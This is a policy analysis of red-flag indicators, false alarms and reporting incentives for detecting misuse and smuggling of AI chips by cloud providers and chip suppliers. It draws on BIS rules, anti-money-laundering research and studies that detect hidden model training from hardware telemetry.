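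Payment, the missing subject, matters more for cloud providers than for chip sellers, because a provider receives money every month and may have little other evidence. BIS's older list has one payment flag, for a customer willing to pay cash for an expensive item that buyers would usually finance. A careful front company would move its backer's money into its own account and pay the bill from there. If a less careful one let the backer pay directly, the provider would notice only by comparing the payer's name with the customer's.

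The seven checks rely heavily on written assurances from customers and data centers. BIS wants sellers to examine the customer's incorporation date, ownership, intended use and power supply, and to warn the customer that the chips may need a license. The customer should certify who will use the chips and for what. The data center should confirm in writing that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. If the customer is a cloud company, BIS also suggests that it sign a statement that it is not giving restricted customers access to the chips for training AI models.

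Signed statements from customers rarely expose a smuggler directly, because a smuggler will sign almost anything. They are still useful, because BIS treats a refusal to sign as a possible red flag, and a false statement may be easier to prove later than an intention to smuggle. BIS recommends that suppliers also visit data centers or send independent auditors. A large server builder can afford that, but a reseller with ten employees probably can't do it for every order.

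### The older list and the November 2026 rule

The supplement to Part 732 contained 29 red flags in January 2026. BIS wrote the early ones for goods of every kind. One covers products that do not fit the buyer's business, and BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Six of the first twelve flags are easy to apply to cloud rental, such as the one for a customer that wants a product without understanding how it performs, but those on packaging and shipping routes are not.

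Most of the later flags concern chipmaking, and some of them are not really indicators. The heading calls the entries "possible indicators", but in a few of them BIS tells exporters they "must resolve" the flag before going ahead. One applies to certain foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain "at least one integrated circuit", which nearly every modern machine does. This is a legal presumption about which machines the rules cover, not a sign that the buyer is dishonest. Sales staff need the warning signs and lawyers need the presumptions, so separate documents would be easier to use.

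The legal status of the list is also awkward. It opens with a statement that the guidance does not "change or interpret" the export rules, but further down it appears to impose duties on exporters. BIS (2004) proposed deleting that statement and building the red flags into its planned safe harbor, but the statement is still there.

Only one of the 29 flags was written specifically for cloud providers. BIS (2025) added it as number 28 in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied when a provider helped train a model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) fell under 4E091, the export category for the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside a short list of favored countries. BIS was worried about the customer sending the finished weights abroad without a license, not about the rental itself, so it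 told the provider to ask whether the customer planned to do so.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the policy behind this flag, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Number 28 was still in the supplement the following January. The November 2026 rule then removed category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster, which leaves the flag with no models to apply to. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists Part 732 among the parts that the rule amends, so suppliers should take the list of flags from the current regulation and not from an old compliance manual.

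Number 29 would require an exporter that knows a foreign company has owners on certain US restricted-party lists to work out what percentage they own. If the exporter can't, it would have to get a license where one is required. BIS introduced number 29 in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. Suppliers may have to start calculating these percentages in five weeks, or BIS may postpone the duty again. Either way, the November rule requires them to look into their customers' ownership.

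The May 2025 guidance is also out of date. Its cloud flag has no minimum size, so it would catch a provider in Singapore that runs a Chinese retailer's shopping assistant on eight H100s, because the provider cannot confirm that all its users have headquarters outside China. Eight chips are far below the limit in section 744.24. A competitor that rents 2,000 H100s to the London subsidiary of a Chinese company might truthfully say that all its users have headquarters outside China, yet it needs a license because the November rule counts the ultimate parent. The flag on purchasers' countries also omits the five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, that the rule added. Suppliers can still ask for an updated list in their comments on the rule.

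### Fixed rules, case studies and chemicals

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a different approach for chip factories, giving them what it called "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting sales that might lead to diversion. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless its customer is an approved or authorized designer. It can overcome the presumption only in set ways, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule narrowed those ways for designers that are located, or have parent companies, in certain places.

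With a presumption like this, a factory knows when it may stop asking questions, which is often unclear with a red flag. This works because engineers can measure some of a chip's properties. For example, one flag in the supplement concerns products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory that a factory makes for a company in a restricted country. BIS explains how to count the transistors. The factory first multiplies the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area, which may give a number that is much too high. If even that number is below 50 billion, the factory can stop. Otherwise, it can make a better estimate from the design file.

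Cloud providers could work in the same order, starting by using the customer's bill to estimate the most computing the customer could have used. If this is too little for the kind of misuse in question, the provider does not need to ask the customer about that misuse. But no calculation can show whether a customer's stated owner is the real one, so cloud providers will always need to use a good deal of judgment when applying indicators.

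The Financial Action Task Force faced a similar problem in 2020, when it wrote indicators for virtual assets such as Bitcoin. Crypto exchanges were fairly new to filing suspicion reports, and many of their customers wanted privacy for ordinary reasons. The Task Force worked from cases that governments sent in, and sorted the indicators by what an exchange could observe, such as the size and timing of transactions, tools that hide a user's identity, and where the money came from. It warned that one indicator alone might not justify suspicion. Cloud regulators could sort their indicators the same way now and add cases as suppliers start reporting.

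The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors (Regulation 2019/1148) deals with chemicals that have both harmless uses and uses in bombs. Here the indicators are in the law itself. A seller has to consider all the circumstances, in particular whether the customer:

- is unclear about the intended use;
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly;
- wants unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations;
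- will not prove their identity or address;
- insists on an unusual way of paying.

Each of these indicators describes customer behavior that a shop assistant can notice without knowing chemistry. An honest customer can also easily resolve the suspicion, as when a hairdresser explains in one sentence why they want hydrogen peroxide.

With small changes in wording, all five indicators would work for AI chip sales and rentals. The second is probably the most useful, because a real AI developer can talk at length about its model, its data and why it needs a certain number of chips, while a front company's director may have only a script. It would be less useful against a barred developer that sends its own engineers to the meeting, because those engineers would know exactly what the chips were for.

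### Testing the indicators on smuggling and model copying

The Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that smugglers shipped servers to China and left replicas for inspectors to find, suggests that the BIS list might not stop a determined group. The capacity flag would not necessarily have helped, because the facility may have had enough power and space. A signed statement would not have helped either. Even the site visit that BIS recommends could have failed, since the replicas were allegedly meant to satisfy a visitor.

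The better signs were ones that would be hard to fake with replicas. Servers in use draw power, produce heat and exchange data with the outside world, so whoever ran the facility's power and network could have noticed that the replicas did none of these things. The manufacturer might have noticed that nobody asked for spare parts or software updates. The supplement has a similar flag for a customer that turns down routine installation or maintenance. An inspector could also have asked to switch on a few machines chosen at random and read their serial numbers from the software. These signs would have appeared only after the real servers had left, too late to stop the first shipment but perhaps in time to stop the next one.

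The case also suggests that it matters who applies the indicators. A seller's employees who help a smuggler will not report that customer, however good the list is. BIS tells companies to ensure that red flags reach "responsible senior officials". For large orders, it would be safer if someone who earns no commission on the sale compared the customer's answers with the shipping, payment and support records.

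Mass copying of a company's AI model would leave different signs. The copier needs only accounts, so the BIS flags on delivery addresses and power supplies don't apply. The model's owner might see a few hundred accounts opened in the same week, paid for from the same source and used to send similar questions day and night. Each account on its own could pass for a busy customer's. The indicator therefore has to describe the group, with an exception for innocent groups, such as 300 students who open accounts for the same course and ask about the same homework.

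An indicator for model copying therefore belongs in rules for companies that sell access to models. If it were on a list for cloud providers, they would only report busy servers. But a cloud provider that later rents chips to the copier for training might recognize the copier's payment details if the model's owner had shared them.

### Rules for drafting

An indicator should describe what a customer does, not where its staff or founders come from. This is hard in export control, because the legality of a sale can depend on where a company or its parent is headquartered. A supplier has to establish these facts for every large customer, and it can ask them all the same questions. A refusal to answer is suspicious, as is an answer that conflicts with the records. BIS's flag on differences between the English and other versions of a company's website needs rewriting because it can apply only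 to companies that publish in another language. A Danish biotech company may have a thin English site because it has not paid a translator. "The company gives inconsistent information about its owners or location" would cover the same deception without singling out foreign companies.

Each indicator also needs at least one innocent explanation and a question that helps to tell whether it applies. Good questions are easy for honest customers to answer and hard for dishonest ones. For example, a seller that doubts a data center's capacity can ask for its electricity contract. A real operator can send this in ten minutes, while a fake one would have to forge a document that the seller could check with the power company. "Do you have enough power?" is a much worse question, because both would say yes. The supplement already does this well in one case. If a bridge or tunnel connects a chip factory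 to a more advanced one, BIS treats the two as one facility, but under the red flag, an official opinion from BIS will settle the matter.

A list should say when one sign is enough and when a supplier needs several. A simple way to think about the strength of a sign is to compare how often it appears among dishonest and honest customers:

strength = share of dishonest customers that show the sign ÷ share of honest customers that show it

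Suppose that 60 percent of front companies and 30 percent of honest start-ups have almost no web presence. That sign has a strength of 2, so it doubles the odds that a customer is a front. If 20 percent of front companies but only 1 percent of honest customers give conflicting answers about their parent company, that sign has a strength of 20. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for computing customers, but even rough guesses would help an author decide which signs to keep.

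Reporting every customer who shows four signs makes sense only if the signs are independent. Four independent signs that each double the odds of misuse would together multiply them by 16. But a recent incorporation date, no earlier purchases, a home address and a bare website often all appear because the company is new, so together they may be little stronger than one of them alone. An honest founder who started an AI company at home last spring would show all four. A smuggler might avoid them all by buying a ten-year-old company with an office and a website.

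A better rule would require signs on different subjects, such as an evasive answer about ownership and a payment from an unrelated company. One sign should be enough if it contradicts what the customer said about a fact that determines whether the sale is legal, and the supplier can find no good explanation. For example, a server delivered to Johor might connect from an address in Shenzhen to request software updates. The supplier should first rule out a network error or an approved move, but it should not have to wait for a second sign before reporting.

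Finally, a list of indicators needs a review date. Red flag 28 stayed in the supplement after the government had stopped enforcing the rule behind it, and the October 2022 date in the newer guidance becomes less informative about a customer every year. A yearly review could remove any indicator that had produced many reports but no useful ones. The authority would need to know which indicator had prompted each report, which a box on the reporting form could easily record. BIS has counted how many coded bank reports its analysts acted on, so it could do the same for individual indicators. A sign of rare but very serious misuse should stay on the list even after a year without a case.

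### Publishing the list or keeping it confidential

BIS publishes its red flags, so smugglers can read them too. A smuggler who reads the May 2025 guidance learns to use a company that existed before October 2022, rent a real office and set up a decent website. These precautions cost very little compared with a shipment of AI servers. A confidential list would not give smugglers this help, and the authority could change it quickly when they changed their methods.

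However, the list would be hard to keep confidential. It would have to reach server builders, distributors, small resellers and cloud companies in many countries, and some of their employees might be helping smugglers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. It would also be unfair to penalize a supplier for missing a sign that nobody had told it about. If only the largest providers received the list, dishonest customers would have another reason to go to small ones.

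Publishing the indicators helps small suppliers most, because they have no intelligence team to work them out. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, is about how to keep export compliance manageable for companies while BIS concentrates on enforcement, and a clear public list is an inexpensive way to do that. Honest customers also benefit, because a start-up that knows a provider will ask about its investors can gather the documents before it needs the chips.

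An authority should probably publish the indicators that are hard to avoid even when customers know them, and withhold those that are easy to avoid. It loses little by publishing an indicator about electricity supply, because a smuggler who reads it still has to find a building with enough power. It can also say in general terms that accounts with a common source of payment deserve a closer look, but it should withhold the details that make detection work, such as the names of known front companies, the bank accounts they use, or how many days apart the accounts opened. The authority could send these details to the suppliers most likely to encounter them, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish them once they are no longer useful.

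Some smugglers would probably still respond to a public list of indicators by behaving more like ordinary customers. This has some value if it makes smuggling slower and more expensive. A front company that needs a real building, a power contract and engineers who can discuss its work costs much more than one that needs only a website.

### Sample indicators

The indicators below are examples, not an official list, and nobody has tested them on real customers. The third could justify a report by itself if the customer had no good explanation. For the others, the supplier should usually question the customer first, and report only if the answer is poor or an indicator on a different subject supports the suspicion.

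| Who could notice | Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer orders far more servers than its site can power | The site is still under construction | The electricity contract and completion date |
| Distributor | After approval, the buyer changes the delivery address to a freight company and will not name the final site | The buyer needs storage until its building is ready | The final address, and proof of arrival |
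| Server builder | A server asks for updates or repairs from a country other than the one on the order | The owner moved it with permission, or a network fault gave the wrong location | The license or transfer papers, and a second location check |
| Server builder | The buyer of a large order declines installation, and nobody asks for parts or updates for months | The buyer has its own engineers | A live test of a few machines chosen at random |
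| Data center operator | A tenant says its servers are running, but they draw almost no power for weeks | The tenant has delayed its launch | A joint visit to switch them on |
| Cloud provider | A customer above the size limit gives conflicting answers about its ultimate parent | Another company has just bought it | The sale agreement or ownership records |
| Cloud provider | A company with no visible link to the customer pays its bills | A parent company or purchasing agent pays | The contract between the two |
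| Cloud provider | Several accounts open together, share a source of payment and exceed the size limit only when combined | Separate teams at one company have their own budgets | A list of accounts from the company's head office |
| Cloud provider | A customer that says it runs a shopping recommender keeps a large, tightly connected cluster busy for weeks in a pattern typical of training a language model | It is developing a new product | A technical explanation from its engineers, and a check on whether the recommender exception still applies |
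| Cloud provider | A new customer has the same contacts, payment account and unusual technical requirements as one the provider dropped | An employee or consultant moved between two unrelated companies | Ownership records, and a call to the new company's directors |

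## False alarms and over-reporting

If very few customers misuse their chips, even a good indicator will mostly flag honest customers. This does little harm as long as suppliers check each flagged customer before reporting. They have less reason to check carefully if the law punishes them heavily for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer. Banks have worked under roughly those incentives for decades.

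### Why most flagged customers are honest

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers and 10 of them are misusing its chips. It flags every customer whose bills an unrelated company pays, and this catches 80 percent of the misusers and 2 percent of everyone else. (These figures are invented, like the other customer numbers and dollar amounts in the examples below, because nobody has measured the real ones.)

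true flags = 10 × 80% = 8

false flags = 9,990 × 2% ≈ 200

share of flags that are right = 8 ÷ 208 ≈ 3.8%

A sign that is 40 times as common among misusers as among honest customers is very strong evidence. But the provider has 999 honest customers for every misuser, so over 96 percent of the flags are still wrong.

The provider could also look for a second sign, such as conflicting answers about who owns the customer. If this sign has the same error rates, the result depends on whether the provider requires both signs or only one, and on whether the same honest customers tend to show both.

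| Rule for flagging a customer | Misusers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Misusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment sign alone | 8 | 200 | 4% | 2 |
| Both signs, if they are independent | 6.4 | 4 | 62% | 3.6 |
| Both signs, if a quarter of the honest customers with the payment sign also show the ownership sign | 6.4 | 50 | 11% | 3.6 |
| Either sign, if they are independent | 9.6 | 396 | 2% | 0.4 |

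The fractions are averages over many such providers. Requiring both signs removes most of the false flags, but the provider misses 3.6 misusers instead of 2. The 62 percent figure also holds only if the signs are independent, but a start-up whose parent company has just changed could easily show both. If the signs overlap that much, nearly nine in ten flags would again be wrong.

The provider could instead apply the payment sign only to its largest customers. If five of the ten misusers are among its 200 largest customers, the sign would flag four of those misusers and about four honest customers, so about half the flags would be right. This is a good reason to concentrate checks on large rentals, although the provider would then miss the five misusers who rent less.

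Repeating a check flags more honest customers. If the provider ran the payment check every month, and a random 2 percent of honest customers failed it each time, about 22 percent would have at least one flag by the end of the year. In practice the same customers would probably fail repeatedly, so the figure would be lower.

A flag is only a reason to ask the customer about the payment, though. Most of the 200 honest customers could explain it in one email, and a provider with 10,000 customers should be able to send 208 emails. The serious harm comes if the provider passes all 208 names to the authority without asking first.

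### Recognizing the job from power and hardware readings

Providers would raise fewer false alarms if they had better evidence, such as a way to tell what a customer's chips are doing without reading the customer's work. Three studies from 2026 tried to recognize AI training this way, measuring at different distances from the chip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that recognized 98.9 percent of the training in its tests and mistook 3.1 percent of the other work for training. The software classified half-minute samples of nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The samples came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with readings taken once a second. The runs included training, using finished models, and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

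The method works partly because training needs about three times as much computation as running a finished model on the same amount of text. A customer can spread that extra work out or mix it with other jobs, but can't avoid it. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, including idle periods, imitation of cryptocurrency mining, and short bursts of training between ordinary requests. Once the software had been trained on a disguise, it caught it every time. It did worst against new disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version of the software, catching between 43 and 87 percent. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. However, the largest machines in the tests had only eight.

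Even these error rates produce many false alarms when hidden training is rare. Suppose 1,000 customers say they only run finished models, and five of them are secretly training new ones. One half-minute check of each customer would catch all five but also flag about 30 honest customers, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Watching for longer would reduce false alarms if the errors were random, but not if some honest jobs always look like training.

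The provider must also be able to trust the readings. It can collect them itself from virtual machines, but a bare-metal customer could send false numbers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power at the end of each step, when it updates the model's weights.

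Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and the software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time without prior examples of them. The fourth disguise inserted brief updates to a small set of added weights, a less resource-intensive form of training called LoRA, between long stretches of ordinary use. The software caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the momentary dip in power. They wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so a different disguise might well evade it more often. They also tested only one chip and made sure that every recording of ordinary training included a complete update.

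Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect large training runs from the power meter of a whole building. In such a run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their software tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings without a large training run.

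A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate a data center with no hidden training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results into one running test with a much stricter limit on false alarms. This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step, which hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. The running test still caught 87 percent of these runs within a day. In a small experiment on real hardware, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

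These results still need testing in a real data center. The researchers built the power data from published descriptions of training and their own model of ordinary use. They note that large batches of routine requests might have a similar rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also hide the rhythm, and an honest operator might install them to protect the electricity grid. In the simulations, one job took 90 percent of the computing power, so the method suits a building with one dominant tenant better than one that hundreds of customers share.

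These methods recognize a type of job, not misuse, and training a model is legal for nearly everyone. The result matters only when it contradicts something the customer has said, such as that it only runs finished models. It would not show whether a customer qualifies for the November 2026 rule's exception for recommender systems, because developers train recommenders too. Nor would it reveal that a customer is using a finished model to plan an attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that even the distinction between training and use may become less useful for regulation, as developers improve models' results by giving them more computing power when they answer.

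Billing data is harder to disguise, but researchers have done less to develop it, and for now it is better for ruling out misuse than for detecting it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, rates monitoring the cost and energy of each request as "speculative". Companies that sell access to models already track costs for billing, but the review found no academic work or products that use these records for governance.

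### Why a supplier might report everyone

A supplier also has to decide what to do about customers it cannot clear. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) studies this decision for banks. Banks can face large fines for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. One bank mistakenly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

In a simplified version of the model, a supplier reports a customer when:

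probability of misuse × expected penalty for silence > cost of a report

The expected penalty for failing to report a customer's misuse is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority finds out. A $20 million fine with a one-in-20 chance of discovery is an expected penalty of $1 million. Dividing the cost of a report by the expected penalty gives the cutoff, the lowest probability of misuse at which reporting pays. If a report costs $500 in staff time, the cutoff is $500 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.05 percent.

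In the example above, 10 of 10,000 customers are misusers, so a randomly chosen customer has a 0.1 percent chance of being one, which is twice the cutoff. A supplier that has not screened its customers therefore saves money by reporting all of them, because 10,000 reports cost $5 million, while reporting none would cost an expected $10 million. The authority then receives a complete customer list with no information about whom to investigate.

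If the supplier screens its customers, the chance that a customer without the payment sign is a misuser falls to about 0.02 percent, which is below the cutoff. The supplier would then report only the 208 customers with the sign. It would go back to reporting everyone if the expected penalty rose above about $2.45 million, because a 0.02 percent risk would then cost more than a report.

In Takáts's full model, banks must examine a transaction before they can report it, so even banks that over-report have examined what they report. A cloud provider might be able to skip this step, since its billing system could fill in most of a simple form automatically. An authority that makes reporting too easy could therefore receive reports that nobody has reviewed.

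Takáts also found that fines can be too low. A bank facing a small fine saves money by not monitoring its customers at all. As fines rise, it starts to monitor and reports only suspicious transactions, so prosecutions increase. If fines rise too far, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to what they would be with no reports.

To set a cutoff of 5 percent, the authority could reduce the expected penalty to $10,000 or charge a fee that raises the cost of each report to $50,000. The table assumes that the supplier can screen for the payment and ownership signs, that the two signs are independent, and that the supplier screens only if doing so saves money.

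| Cost of a report | Expected penalty | Cutoff | Whom the supplier reports after screening | The most it would pay to screen one customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1 million | 0.05% | About 405 customers with either sign | $440 |
| $500 | $10,000 | 5% | About 10 customers with both signs | $6 |
| $50,000 | $1 million | 5% | About 10 customers with both signs | $590 |

The lower penalty and the higher cost produce the same cutoff but very different incentives to screen. With a $10,000 penalty, a supplier that never checked its customers would lose only about $100,000 in expected penalties, so it would spend at most a few dollars checking each one. With a $50,000 cost per report, it would still have good reason to investigate, because failing to report and reporting carelessly would both be expensive.

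### Remedies for defensive reporting

Lower penalties are the simplest remedy, and Takáts recommends them wherever fines have become excessive. His model implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate serious crimes harder and catch more of the banks that failed to report. Lower fines may not be right for AI chips, however. If BIS has too few investigators, a supplier that fails to report is unlikely to be caught, so even a large fine may be a modest expected penalty.

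Takáts's second proposal is to charge banks for each report. Every weak report makes stronger ones harder to find, and a fee makes the reporter pay for some of that harm. The government could return the money to the industry so that the fee changed behavior without raising the average bank's costs. It could do the same for cloud providers, for instance by dividing the money according to how many customers each has. But a $50,000 fee would be very hard to defend if it led a small provider that was only 4 percent sure to keep quiet about a real weapons project. An authority that wanted to try fees should probably start much lower and exempt urgent reports.

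Telling companies not to file defensive reports is easier but less effective. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does this in *Defensive STR or SAR Filings* (2021), which says such reports reduce the value of the whole system. Staff learn from this advice what the regulator wants, but a bank still risks as much by not reporting.

Regulators can also judge how a supplier decides what to report, instead of judging each decision. The US bank examiners' manual, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Setting a SAR Precedent*, calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective way of making these decisions, not on individual decisions.

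This approach fits the model well because it separates the penalties for failing to check a customer and for misjudging one, which a fine for missed cases combines. A supplier that checked a customer properly and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion would have little to fear, so it would not need to report the customer to protect itself. A supplier that never checked would still face a large penalty. Takáts proposed something similar, a period free of fines for banks that report well.

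FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to focus enforcement on serious failures would write part of this approach into the rules for banks. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director described much the same policy in 2014. Banks kept filing more reports anyway, which suggests that an informal promise of leniency does not reassure them much.

Judging the process requires someone to inspect it. Banks have regular examiners, but no US agency examines how cloud providers decide whether to report a customer. Suppliers may also learn to keep tidy files instead of making good decisions. An examiner could guard against this by choosing a few cleared customers at random and checking whether the evidence supports the explanation in the file.

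### Does the banking evidence support the model?

In the early 2000s, American banks behaved much as Takáts's model predicts. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew about twice as fast after 2001 as before, while federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing reports whether or not they found the conduct suspicious. These trends are consistent with the model, but prosecutions may also have fallen because prosecutors turned to other crimes after the attacks of September 2001, and estimates of the amount of money laundered are too rough to show whether laundering became less common.

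In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an investigator at the US tax agency said of over-reporting, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." In large districts, his teams download thousands of suspicious activity reports (SARs) a month and have to sort them quickly.

Comparisons between countries give mixed support. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with money-laundering convictions over the following years. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though each extra report added less than the last. The link disappeared once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. This suggests that demanding more reports is a poor way to get more convictions.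 The study did not measure fines, so it does not show that high fines caused the excess reports. It also leaves out convictions for other crimes that the reports helped secure.

The best evidence against a simple reading of Takáts's model comes from Italy. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential data on inspections, the quality of reports and what investigators did with them. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, including more that were useful to investigators, and there were some signs that they had also become better at screening. Pressure can therefore improve reporting, at least when it comes from inspectors who look at how a bank works. The result is compatible with the model if Italian banks had previously been under too little pressure, but it is a good reason not to treat every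 rise in reports as crying wolf.

The model also assumes that the government sees only whether a bank filed a report, not how strong the bank's suspicion was. Real reports include explanations, names and sometimes codes, so an authority can search for what it needs and set the weaker reports aside. Over-reporting should do less damage when reports are well labelled, although staff still have to read the ones that match a search.

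Takáts treats banks as honest informants who care only about fines and the costs of monitoring and reporting. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found that American banks under more pressure to make profits adopted laxer reporting policies, which attracted criminal customers. Cloud providers could face the same temptation with their largest accounts. Suppose a customer brings in $20 million of profit, and a report carries a 2 percent chance of losing it. The expected cost of reporting is then $400,000 plus staff time, and with a $1 million expected penalty the cutoff for reporting rises to about 40 percent. The same provider could report hundreds of harmless small customers but not a large one it had good reason to suspect.

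## From an alert to a report

Suppliers can be tempted to go easy on a large account, which is one reason to decide in advance who handles an alert, in what order and by when. The seven steps below roughly follow what banks do, adjusted for companies with fewer customers and less experience of reporting.

### The seven steps

An alert can come from software, such as a monthly check for bills paid by an unrelated company, or from an employee. Suppliers can easily forget to plan for alerts from employees. A salesperson who finds a customer evasive should be able to report it to the same queue that receives alerts from the billing and network teams.

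In the first review, an analyst uses only records the supplier already has. The analyst checks whether somebody typed the wrong country, whether another file explains why an unrelated party is paying, and whether the customer rents enough chips to do what the alert suggests. The supplier has to choose how much time to allow, because an analyst who must close forty alerts a day will start copying the last analyst's reasoning, but without a target an analyst may spend a week on a start-up with a bare website.

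If the records don't settle the matter, the supplier questions the customer. The account manager knows the customer best but may coach it ("just tell us it's for drug discovery"), so the analyst should write the questions even if the account manager sends them. The questions shouldn't suggest an answer, so "Who is your ultimate parent?" is better than "Can you confirm that you have no Chinese parent?"

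A poor answer goes to a named officer, who can see every department's records and file a report without the sales director's approval. British banks have to appoint such an officer. In a cloud company with fifty employees, the only person senior enough may also be responsible for revenue. Such a company could give the role to an outside compliance firm, which would be more independent but would know the customers less well. The officer also needs a deputy so that suspicions are not left waiting while the officer is on holiday.

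The officer then decides whether the facts meet the legal trigger. The procedure should set a deadline for this decision, because the officer can always put off an unwelcome decision about a large account by asking the customer another question. The officer needs to know how many chips the customer rents, but doesn't need to know how those rentals affect the sales team's bonuses.

If the facts meet the trigger, the officer files a report. If they don't, the officer records the reason in two or three sentences, because an examiner who later picks cleared customers at random will have nothing else to check. The reason must be specific enough to check, such as "The parent's head of research confirmed the project by telephone on April 15" rather than "No concerns."

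Customers need follow-up whether they were cleared or reported. A cleared customer can change owners, and a reported one can do something new that the authority should hear about. Reviews after a specific event, such as a new payer or a doubled order, are probably better than reviews at fixed intervals, which can become a formality, as banks' 90-day reviews did.

### Lessons from child-abuse reporting

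American online services have long reported child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report such material "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offense. It does not have to monitor its users or search for the material, though many companies choose to. If it learns only that an offense may be planned or imminent, reporting is optional. A large company that knowingly and willfully fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure.

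The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to work out where the offense happened and passes the report to the police there. The law leaves the report's contents to the company's "sole discretion", so a nearly empty report can comply.

Many reports have contained very little information. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, nearly all from just over 300 companies. More than 10 percent of the companies' reports had too little information to show where the offense occurred. NCMEC classifies reports as "informational" if they say too little to act on or repeat images that have already spread widely. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Reporting by Online Platforms* puts that category at about half of all reports in 2022 and 2023 and 22 percent in 2024. It attributes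 only part of the fall to better reporting.

*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study, draws on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. Many of them called the reporting system enormously valuable, but police officers could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who uploaded a single file, with nothing to show that one would lead nowhere and the other would uncover a child in continuing danger.

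Some of the causes were mundane: executives would not spare engineers to make sure the form's fields were accurate, and staff who knew how to write a good report left. Companies also often did not indicate whether anyone had looked at a reported file. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open such a file unless somebody at the company has already looked at it, so one unticked box could create hours of work.

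NCMEC also hesitated to tell companies how to do better. Another appeals court had held in 2016 that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. If it told companies what to look for, their searches might count as government searches, which generally need a warrant. For an authority receiving reports on computing customers, this would be less of a problem with billing records, which belong to the supplier, than with customers' files. The authority could safely specify what a report must contain, but should be much more careful about telling suppliers to search what customers store.

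Amazon provided the most extreme example of bad reporting in 2025. Its software scanned images and videos from the public web before Amazon used them to train AI models, and Amazon reported 1,098,047 possible matches, about 5 percent of everything the CyberTipline received that year. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says these reports "contained no actionable information". Amazon's staff later reviewed the matches and found that 99.60 percent were false positives and 4,376 were real. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted the false positives and sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed cases.

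Amazon was checking web pages, so it had no customer to name. But the case shows that even actual knowledge, the narrowest trigger, does not prevent over-reporting if software files the reports and companies face fines only for failing to report. Amazon skipped the first review, and a cloud provider whose billing system filled in the forms could make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

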